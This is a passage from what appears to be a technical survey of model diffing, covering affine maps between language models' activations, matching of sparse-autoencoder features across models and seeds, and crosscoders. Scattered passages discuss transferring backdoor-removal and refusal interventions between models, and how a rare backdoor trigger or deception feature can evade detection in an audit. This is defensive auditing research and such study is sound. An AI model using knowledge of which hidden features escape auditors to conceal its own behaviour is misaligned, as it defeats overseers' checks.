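and biases $b_{\text{in}}+W_{\text{in}}c$ and $Mb_{\text{out}}+b$. If A is narrower than B, the moved dictionary can write to at most $d_A$ of B's dimensions, and it reconstructs B's activations worse than an SAE trained on B. It is still a useful starting point. Between two Pythia models, continuing from the moved SAE took 30% to 50% less computation to reach about 90% of variance explained than training from scratch.

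### Transfers within a model family

Chen and colleagues used only pairs of models from the same family, which share a tokenizer and training data. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, penalizing the difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model's space and back. To test the maps by stitching, they ran one model up to the chosen layer, mapped its activation into the other model's space, and ran the other model's remaining layers on the result. The numbers below are next-token losses, so lower is better.

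| Pair (small, large) | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models. This is fair for GPT-2, where the small model followed by the upper layers of the large one does as well as the small model alone. For Gemma, the same combination does far worse than either model, so an affine map can reduce performance considerably even between models in the same family.

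A probe trained on the whole activation of Pythia-70M transferred well to Pythia-160M, where it was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Steering transferred less consistently. Between the two Gemma models, transferred directions for switching the reply from English to another European language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for languages that occur more often. Steering toward general formatting instructions was weaker.

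The researchers also tested which kinds of SAE features transfer well. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the content but keep the structure. They classed a feature as structural if it fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise. For each feature, they multiplied its strength by its direct effect on the score of the next token, and correlated this product before and after the transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Averages over all features can therefore mislead in diffing, since the features an auditor cares about are mostly semantic.

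Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to transfer safety interventions between models, both for removing a backdoor and for refusing harmful prompts. They used smaller Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to align larger ones. They also used autoencoders as maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version, to switch behaviors on and off. The interventions worked in practice, but each needs the map to preserve only one direction, so these results are little evidence of how well the maps preserve the rest of the space.

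### Probes and steering across three families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probe transfer and steering transfer on the same models, which earlier work had not done. They used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at about 44% of each model's depth. For each of the six ordered pairs of models, they fitted ridge maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts without concept labels. These texts were 6,400 sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. They then used the maps to transfer probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment, giving twelve combinations of model pair and concept.

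They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. If the target model's own probe reaches 0.96 and the moved probe 0.89, the moved probe keeps $0.39/0.46$, or 85%, of the performance above chance. For steering, they measured how far the direction shifts the model's predictions toward true answers or positive words. They chose strengths at which every direction changed predictions on neutral text by the same small amount, so that no direction would score higher just because it was applied more strongly.

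Moved probes kept 81% to 91% in all twelve cases. Moved steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own direction. In 11 of the 12 cases, the steering direction kept less than the probe did. Before the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker had defined 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By those criteria, nine cases are inconclusive, mostly because steering kept between 50% and 80%. Two cases count as shared for both probes and steering, and one for probes only.

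The gap between probes and steering is probably real but smaller than it looks. AUROC flattens out near 1, so a moved probe can lose a third of its separation between the two groups and still keep about 85% of its AUROC's margin above chance. Measured by separation, moved probes kept 65% to 79% and kept more than steering did in nine of the twelve cases. Those cases come from only three models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

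The experiment shows that the choice of transfer rule matters. Probes moved into Gemma kept between −10% and 17% with the forward map, and 86% to 91% with the correct rule. For steering, the forward map was better in all twelve cases. A rotation transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in ten cases, and did clearly worse only for sentiment probes moved into Gemma.

A mapped direction can also work when it isn't aligned with the target model's own direction. The sentiment directions mapped into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, yet they steered at 72% and 70% of its strength. Comparing angles alone would have suggested that the models' sentiment directions had nothing in common.

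### Five architectures in one space

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi et al., 2026), the five-model rotation study mentioned earlier, covers the widest range of designs. Four of its models are transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B), and the fifth, Mamba-1.4B, is a state-space model. The researchers wrote 200 short texts, 20 in each of ten categories such as facts, questions, logical reasoning, code and non-English text, and later wrote another 200 as a check. They averaged each model's activations over all tokens of a text, so they didn't need to pair tokens across models.

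The first result, a correlation of 0.914 between models in which categories resemble each other, did not hold up. Much of it came from code and foreign languages, which every model places far from everything else. Without those two categories the correlation was 0.808, and shuffled category labels gave 0.627 on average, because even random groups of texts look alike across models due to shallow properties such as word length. The text-by-text comparison held up better. At the final layer, a text had the same nearest neighbor in two models in 32% of cases on the first set and 41% on the second, compared with 0.6% by chance.

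The researchers then reduced every model's activations to 100 dimensions and fitted the consensus space on the eight prose categories. They fitted on 128 texts at a time and tested retrieval among the other 32, where chance accuracy is 0.03. At the final layer, mean accuracy over the 20 ordered pairs of models was 0.907 on the first set and 0.928 on the second. Separate least-squares maps for each pair reached 0.816 and 0.854. In the middle layers, the pairwise maps did better, with accuracies of 0.56 to 0.67, compared with 0.26 to 0.40 for the consensus space.

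The rotation's advantage at the final layer doesn't prove that the models differ only by a rotation. A pairwise linear map has up to 4.2 million free parameters and was fitted to 128 texts without a ridge penalty. Under those conditions, a rotation would have an advantage even if the true relationship included some stretching. A fairer comparison would use thousands of texts and fit the linear maps with a ridge penalty.

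Gabriel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the models having converged at the last layer while still differing in the middle. Uneven variance may be a simpler contributing cause. In the middle layers of the four transformers, two directions hold 98% to 99.8% of the variance. A rotation preserves that imbalance, so those two directions dominate every similarity score, whereas a general linear map can shrink them. Whitening the activations first, as described in the previous section, might recover some of the loss. Sadeghi and Becker's rotations transferred probes well near the middle of larger models, which also suggests that rotations can work in middle layers.

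Mamba is less of an outlier than one might expect from its design. In the raw comparison of neighbors at the final layer, the four pairs that include Mamba scored lowest of the ten, but all four scored at least 35 times chance. The best pairwise map, at 0.97, was between Mamba and SmolLM2. In the consensus space, only Qwen and Mamba scored below 0.80, both narrowly. The gap between Mamba and the transformers was largest at the final layer and nearly vanished at 75% of depth. Averaging over tokens may also understate Mamba's results, because its last token separated the categories better than the average did.

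The consensus space did not work well on some kinds of text that were absent from the fitting data. In pools of ten texts, where chance is 0.10, accuracy was 0.90 for commands and plain lists but only 0.30 for mathematical expressions. Symbols seem to be the difficulty, since accuracy was 0.81 for prose full of numbers and 0.24 for notation full of symbols. Part of the problem may be that the fitting data included too few kinds of text. When the researchers added code and foreign languages, accuracy on held-out texts of those kinds rose from 0.45 to 0.84, while accuracy on the original categories dropped by only 0.02. They had just ten texts of each new kind and did not repeat this test for mathematics.

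They also tried using the space to choose the best model for each question, but found no benefit on four kinds of task. A text's position had seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer correctly, but Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and got 21 of 24 factual ones right, so the position only reflected whether the question was arithmetic or factual. OLMo gave nearly the same useless answer to everything and still aligned with the other models, so models can align well even when their abilities are very different. All five models are small and have had no instruction training, and the researchers wrote every text themselves, so the exact accuracies may not carry over to current systems.

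### Pairs that will not align

Some pairs seem to have no usable map. Before building a shared space, Kim and colleagues screened nine models against Llama-3.2-3B at half depth. They standardized every coordinate and fitted ridge maps in both directions on 40,000 matched positions. They then tested retrieval among 4,096 held-out positions, where chance accuracy is 0.02%, and kept the models that scored above 50%.

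| Model | Retrieval | FVE, from Llama | FVE, to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.408 | 0.356 |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.345 | 0.444 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.400 | 0.380 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.060 | −0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.044 | −0.052 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.180 | −0.030 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.100 | −0.040 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.300 | −1.334 |

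No model scored between 5% and 90%, and the same models passed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference. Kim and colleagues don't identify a cause.

Differences between tokenizers are the most likely reason that mapping works better for some pairs of models than others. Gorbett and Jana mapped the final activations of one model into another and let the second model's output layer choose each next token. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the resulting text correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that match when both tokenizers split the same text. Llama and Qwen match on 92.5% of tokens, and their combinations scored about 4 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with around 7 for single models of similar size. Gemma matches Qwen and Mistral-Nemo on less than 24% of tokens, and those pairs scored below 2. Both pairs that included Mistral-7B failed.

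The output layer can only choose tokens from its own vocabulary, so a tokenizer mismatch would spoil the text even if the two activation spaces lined up. Gorbett and Jana's multiple-choice test supports this reading. Qwen2.5-7B got 68 of 100 questions right when it answered through the output layer of the much smaller Gemma-3-270M, compared with 70 on its own. The two models match on only 23% of tokens, but each answer was a single letter. Token overlap is also the same in both directions, while results sometimes differ. Mapping Mistral-Nemo into Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13, and the reverse scored 1.86. The size of the source model matters too. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 1.83 when mapped into Llama-3-8B, even though they share a tokenizer.

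The same design weakens the evidence above that maps fail below the last layers. Gorbett and Jana sent mapped middle-layer activations directly to the output layer, which normally receives only final-layer activations, so the target's own middle-layer activations might well have produced nonsense too. The successful ridge maps of Kim and colleagues and of Sadeghi and Becker were all near the middle of the models.

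In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026), who both also worked on the ridge screen, found a different set of models that didn't align. They described every direction by its cosines with a model's activations on 300 fixed prompts, which gives all models the same coordinates without fitting a map. For each of ten contrasts, such as harmful versus harmless requests, they took the difference in mean activation as the direction. These directions had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, but only 0.19 between Gemma-2-9B and the rest. The 0.79 is somewhat inflated because Kim and Han picked the layers where the families agreed most. Even so, Mistral-7B aligned with the other three models here, although it failed the ridge screen.

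Gemma-2-9B's result may be due more to the use of mean differences than to the model's concepts. Sadeghi and Becker found that in Gemma-3-12B, the mean difference for truthfulness hardly works as a probe (AUROC 0.60), while a probe that corrects for the spread within each group reaches 0.97. For sentiment, most of the mean difference lies along directions that don't carry the concept. When they applied the correction in both the source model and Gemma-3-12B, the mapped sentiment directions had cosines with Gemma's own of up to 0.50 from Llama and 0.64 from Qwen. If Gemma-2-9B behaves similarly, Kim and Han's method would make it look different from the other models even if it stored the same concepts.

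The other rejections also look less conclusive. Ridge maps out of Gemma-3-12B explained about half of the variance in Llama and Qwen on neutral text. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the map from Qwen2.5-7B into Apertus-8B scored 3.94, which was among their successes. The screen's numbers for Apertus are odd. Llama's activations explain 30% of the variance in Apertus's, nearly as much as in OLMo's, so Llama and Apertus must share linear structure. The best linear map from Apertus to Llama can't do worse than always predicting the mean, yet the fitted map had more than twice that error. With 40,000 positions and roughly 4,000 inputs, overfitting would give an FVE of only about −0.1 even if the data were completely unrelated, so a few extreme activations in the held-out text are a more likely explanation.

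Mismatched positions are another possible explanation, since Kim and colleagues report checking token boundaries only for models that passed. A positive control would help. The design in the forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* includes a pair of Llama models of different sizes as a control, alongside four pairs from different families. If Gemma-3-4B also failed to map to another Gemma, the procedure would probably be at fault. Until someone runs such controls, the screen is best read as a list of models that one particular procedure can connect.

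### What a map can show about individual features

A good map shows that two models share a lot of linear structure on the kind of text used for the fit, but not that they share any particular feature. Models that passed the screen had nearly perfect retrieval, although the maps explained only 35% to 44% of the variance. This is possible because picking one text out of 4,096 requires only a small part of the information in an activation. The unexplained variance could include features exclusive to one model, shared concepts whose representations are related nonlinearly, or noise.

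A high FVE doesn't rule out an important exclusive feature either. If the trigger in the example with models A and C is as rare as in the earlier CKA example, its variance is about 0.009, compared with 1 for each of the other two concepts. The map from A to C then explains $3/3.009$, or 99.7%, of the variance but misses the trigger completely.

A feature that doesn't survive the map isn't necessarily exclusive. Ridge regression shrinks rare concepts the most. For a direction with variance $s^2$ that is uncorrelated with the others, the fitted map keeps a fraction

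$$\frac{ns^2}{ns^2+\alpha}$$

of the true slope. With 10,000 texts and $\alpha=100$, that is 99% for a concept with variance 1 but only 47% for one with variance 0.009. If the texts never contain the concept at all, the map has no way to learn where it belongs in the other model. This would also distort the exclusivity score, which depends on how a feature's steering effect survives such a map.

Testing each feature separately, on texts that contain the concept, is more informative. The researcher can predict the feature's strength in A from B's activations and check the prediction on held-out tokens. If the prediction is accurate, B contains the information in linear form, regardless of the overall FVE. If it is inaccurate, B may still represent the concept nonlinearly or at another layer.

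## Matching the features of dictionaries trained separately

A linear map relates two whole activation spaces without identifying individual features. To compare features, a researcher can train an SAE on each model, run both models on the same text, and pair the features whose strengths rise and fall together. Each feature has one strength per token, so over $T$ paired tokens it has a list of $T$ strengths, whatever the width of its model. Researchers can compare these lists even though they can't compare the decoder directions.

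### Pairing features by correlation

Let $z^A_{i,t}$ be the strength of feature $i$ of model A on token $t$, and $\bar z^A_i$ its mean over all tokens. The usual score for a pair of features is the Pearson correlation:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (z^A_{i,t}-\bar z^A_i)(z^B_{j,t}-\bar z^B_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z^A_{i,t}-\bar z^A_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z^B_{j,t}-\bar z^B_j)^2}} .$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and multiplying all of a feature's strengths by a constant doesn't change it.

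Many-to-one matching pairs each feature of A with the feature of B that correlates with it most, even if several features of A share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.

Suppose each dictionary has three features and the text has six tokens:

| Token | A: March | A: July | A: royalty | B: months | B: royalty | B: full stop |
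|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| king | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| July | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| queen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The correlations are:

| | B: months | B: royalty | B: full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: March | 0.80 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| A: July | 0.43 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| A: royalty | −0.45 | 0.93 | −0.29 |

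The royalty features match well even though B's strengths are at least ten times as large. Many-to-one matching reasonably pairs both March and July with B's months feature. One-to-one matching pairs only March with the months feature, so July is paired with the full-stop feature, with a score of −0.20. Any sensible threshold would reject that pair, and July would then look exclusive to A, although B also responds to it.

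A high correlation shows that two features fire together, but not that they do the same thing. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features of the same model can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. If the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of the two features' effects on the output would equal the similarity of their strengths times the cosine between the output changes their directions cause. Firing together would then be necessary but not sufficient for having the same effect.

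### The 2024 comparison of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models

Earlier work had correlated features between one-layer toy models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, extended this to full language models: Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B. They correlated feature strengths token by token, so the models in each pair had to share a tokenizer. They used public SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features and 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text for the main comparisons.

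A sample of 30,000 tokens is very little text for rare features. If two features each fire on three of those tokens, at equal strengths, and have one token in common, their correlation is about 0.33. With thousands of candidates for every feature, some matches will be coincidences.

Lan and colleagues then filtered the pairs, removing features whose top five tokens included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding. Models often store information about a whole phrase at its punctuation mark, so a feature for names and a feature for food may both fire on "!". They also required paired features to share at least one of their top five tokens, dropped correlations below 0.1, and removed many-to-one pairs. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

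They tested whether the paired features are arranged the same way in both models. They applied SVCCA, the canonical-correlation measure from the first section, to the decoder directions, with one row per feature instead of per text. They also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the distances between all features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs at random.

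SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was lower, at 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. The two Llama models scored 0.3 on SVCCA at layer 25, where 7% of the pairs passed the filters. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer scored no better than chance.

Lan and colleagues also selected groups of features by the words that activate them. The table gives SVCCA scores for layers 3 and 5 of the two Pythia models and layers 12 and 14 of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets.

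| Group | Pythia: features | Pythia: SVCCA | Gemma: features | Gemma: SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

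Every group beat its shuffled baseline except countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). The baseline rises as the groups get smaller, so the 0.83 for 24 emotion features doesn't show that emotions are more alike across models than time words are.

These results are good evidence that many common concepts are arranged similarly in related models. They are less useful for diffing because they describe only the pairs that passed the filters. The discarded 80% is a mix of features without a counterpart, features that fire on punctuation, and features that share a partner, like July in the example. The scores are also sensitive to the filters. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing many-to-one pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

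Pairing by text windows, described earlier, means that matching no longer requires a shared tokenizer, and researchers have matched SAE features between a transformer and a state-space model. Ognev and colleagues found that feature strengths correlate 1.8 times as highly across models in their jointly trained dictionary as in dictionaries matched after training. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) computes one correlation between two whole dictionaries, using the best reordering of their features, and tests it against the assumption that the features are independent. The test is needed because the best reordering gives some correlation even between unrelated dictionaries. But the biggest change since 2024 is that researchers better understand how much SAEs vary on their own.

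### Two SAEs on one model already disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Because both SAEs belonged to the same model, Paulo and Belrose could match features by the cosines between their directions. They ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it to the same feature with cosines of at least 0.7.

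Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama-3-8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its alignment with its nearest partner was 0.10.

A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, which is the main objection to this method.

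The problem varies with the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For every feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, probably in part because this test ignores encoder directions and the dictionaries are smaller. SAEs that use a sparsity penalty instead of keeping the $k$ largest strengths were more consistent, with up to 81% stable features, but they explained less variance (83% instead of 89%).

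Unstable features matter less on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still damaged the reconstruction less. The share of unstable features fell with longer training but leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. For an auditor, this is only partly reassuring because a backdoor trigger may also be a rare string of characters.

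The amount of training data strongly affects how many features match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, for one SAE type that keeps only the largest strengths, strict matches by Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so an SAE that reconstructs well may still have an unreliable list of features.

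With a looser criterion, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the features at 5 million tokens. That number probably overstates the agreement. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests the SAEs started from the same random weights. One of these two pairs matches a feature for the word "average" with a feature for mathematical formatting.

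Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random part of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The two most demanding conditions are that training finds the best possible solution and that this solution is unique except for the order of the features. Real SAEs seem to violate at least one of these two. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between separately trained SAEs to the many local optima of the SAE loss.

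### Comparing subspaces instead of features

If two SAEs represent the same region of activation space with different sets of directions, comparing regions instead of individual directions might avoid the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this. Within one SAE, the directions of unstable features concentrate in fewer dimensions than those of stable features. The main directions of the region they occupy fit the unstable features of SAEs trained from other seeds almost as well as they fit those of the original SAE.

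Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a synthetic 32-dimensional dictionary with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs found the region they lie in. Twenty directions crowded into a plane have many nearly equivalent descriptions, and SAEs trained from different seeds learn different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

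Comparing subspaces answers the objection if the question is whether two models are broadly alike. Lan and colleagues' SVCCA scores are a comparison of this kind, and disagreement over individual features needn't lower them much. But comparing subspaces doesn't help to determine whether a model has a particular feature. In GPT-2, the effective dimension of the unstable region is 59% to 65% of the full width, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a region of that size, so a feature lying mostly within it is very weak evidence that the model has that feature.

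### Features that split

July went unmatched in the example because A has a separate feature for each of two months, while B has one feature for both. Such feature splitting is common when dictionaries differ in size, since a larger dictionary often has several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature.

Suvorikova and colleagues derive how much splitting lowers the correlation. Let the whole feature have strength $z$, and let part $i$ have the same strength on its share of the tokens and zero elsewhere. Write $m$ for the average of $z^2$ over all tokens and $m_i$ for the contribution of part $i$'s tokens to that average. Without subtracting means, which hardly matters for features that rarely fire, the correlation between the whole and the part is

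$$\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}} .$$

In the example, March contributes 9 of the 13 units of squared strength, which gives a correlation of 0.83, and July contributes 4, which gives 0.55. The table has 0.80 and 0.43 because the means are not negligible over six tokens. A feature that splits evenly into four parts correlates at 0.5 with each of them. At most two parts of any split feature can pass a threshold of 0.7.

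A related problem is absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate lion feature does. If the general feature loses a share $\varphi$ of its squared strength this way, the correlation between its intact and reduced versions falls to $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$.

Optimal transport allows partial matches. Suvorikova and colleagues give each feature a mass proportional to its average squared strength, then find the way to move one dictionary's mass onto the other's with the least total distance, treating highly correlated features as close together. A feature can divide its mass among several partners. In two SAEs trained on the same small model, 99% of the mass of one feature for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a similar feature in the other SAE, but made up only 55% of that feature's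 mass. A yes-or-no match would hide this difference. The method needs only feature strengths on paired tokens, so it should also work between architectures, although they tested it only between seeds.

Splitting may explain fewer mismatches than expected. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model's activations, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. Li then replaced the single match with a weighted combination of all the other SAE's features, which should recover a feature that had only split. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs with weakly aligned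 directions, and at most 11 of these went from failing to passing. Each SAE had trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million image patches at most, so many of these failures may be due to too little data. The result may not carry over to well-trained SAEs on language models.

### The same-model control

The match rate between two models means little without the match rate between two seeds of one model. Let $s$ be the share of A's features that find a match in a second SAE trained on A, and $m$ the share that find one in B's SAE. Even if B were an exact copy of A, $m$ would only be about $s$. Now suppose that B has a fraction $q$ of the concepts behind A's features, and that B's SAE recovers each of them as reliably as the second SAE on A does. Then

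$$m\approx q\,s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx\frac{m}{s}.$$

If 30% of A's features match features in B and 42% match across seeds, then $q$ is about 0.71. The corrected estimate is that 29% of A's features are exclusive to A, compared with 70% without the correction. Feature splitting between the two models could reduce the estimate further.

Both rates must come from the same tokens, threshold and filters, and from SAEs of the same type, size and amount of training. The published seed rates can't serve as $s$ because they use cosines between directions, and these cosines can't be computed between models, so a researcher has to measure $s$ again with correlations. Measuring $s$ for B is also worthwhile, since B's SAE is the one that may have missed a concept.

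Lan and colleagues' results show why the SAEs' training has to match. When they compared SAEs of different sizes on Pythia-70M, each trained on 100 million tokens, only 3% to 4% of the feature pairs passed the filters. In most comparisons between different models, 10% to 30% passed, but those used public SAEs with far more training (8 billion tokens for Pythia). If this difference in training were ignored, Pythia-70M would seem to have less in common with itself than with Pythia-160M.

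An average match rate doesn't show how often a particular feature recurs. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each SAE, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have gone unmatched. Some features therefore recur almost always and others almost never. When a feature seems exclusive to model A, its own recurrence rate across several SAEs trained on A is more useful than the average. A feature that recurs in 95% of them but is missing from several SAEs trained on B deserves further testing. Its absence from B's SAEs is almost no evidence of exclusivity if it recurs in only 10% of A's.

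Even a stable feature could be missing from B's dictionaries because B uses the concept less often or splits it differently. The previous section's test avoids this problem by predicting the feature's strength from B's activations.

### When matching is still the right choice

Matching is the least compute-intensive way to compare features when good SAEs for both models are already public, as they are for many Pythia, Gemma and Llama models. A researcher only has to run both models and their SAEs on shared text and compute a table of correlations. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features, the table has 268 million entries, which can be computed in blocks. The control is harder to get from public SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so researchers can't use the collection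 to test how much its features depend on the seed.

The method is also well suited to finding the counterpart of a known feature. Someone who has found a deception feature in one model can look for the feature in another model that correlates with it most, then test that feature by steering. A match between separately trained SAEs is more convincing than one in a jointly trained dictionary, because nothing in their training pushes their features to agree. The method is much less suited to listing the features that only one model has.

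## Training one dictionary on both models

When researchers match separately trained dictionaries, they can't easily tell a concept that model B lacks from one that B's dictionary didn't learn. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary from both models' activations. Each feature has a single strength on each token and a separate direction vector in each model, so the two vectors are already paired. A feature that only one model uses should end up with a long vector in that model and a very short one in the other.

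### One strength and two directions

For paired activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, a crosscoder computes

$$z=\sigma(W_A h_A+W_B h_B+b),\qquad \hat h_A=D_A z+c_A,\qquad \hat h_B=D_B z+c_B .$$

Each model has its own encoder matrix, $W_A$ or $W_B$. The outputs of the two encoders add up to one list of strengths $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero. The decoder matrices $D_A$ and $D_B$ then rebuild the two models' activations from the same strengths. Column $i$ of $D_A$ is the direction of feature $i$ in A, written $d_i^A$, and column $i$ of $D_B$ is its direction in B. The two models can have different widths, because only the number of features has to match across the matrices.

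The original version, by Lindsey and colleagues, minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\|h_A-\hat h_A\|^2+\|h_B-\hat h_B\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\left(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\right).$$

Unlike in most SAEs, the decoder lengths can vary, because they show how much each model uses a feature. The penalty multiplies the strengths by these lengths, so training can't lower it just by rescaling.

Adding the two lengths pushes small directions toward zero much more strongly than penalizing both directions as one long vector with length $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2+\|d_i^B\|^2}$. If a feature has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B, removing the small direction lowers the summed penalty by 9% but the joint penalty by only 0.5%. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 research note from Anthropic, report that the joint penalty doesn't produce exclusive features.

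Many newer crosscoders drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly, with a rule called BatchTopK. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which every feature gets a score on every token, equal to its strength times the sum of its two decoder lengths. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the rule keeps the strengths with the $nk$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each token then has $k$ active features on average, though the number varies. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

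Both models' activations contribute to the single strength, so it doesn't show which model made a feature fire. Yu, Ye and colleagues ran into this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026), when they compared a small student model before and after training with a larger teacher. Feeding in one model's activation and leaving the other inputs empty was unreliable for the two versions of the student, because their activations differ by only 7% to 12%. With activations that similar, training determines the sum of the two encoders but leaves the split between them close to its random starting point. Yu and colleagues instead put the same activation into both student inputs, which works for two versions of one model but not for models with different widths or unrelated coordinates. When the architectures differ, the decoder directions are usually the main evidence of which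 model uses a feature.

### Relative decoder norm

The usual measure of that evidence is the relative decoder norm, which is A's share of the feature's total decoder length:

$$\mathcal R_i^A=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|} .$$

Suppose a crosscoder perfectly recovers the concepts of models A and C from the earlier example of a linear map:

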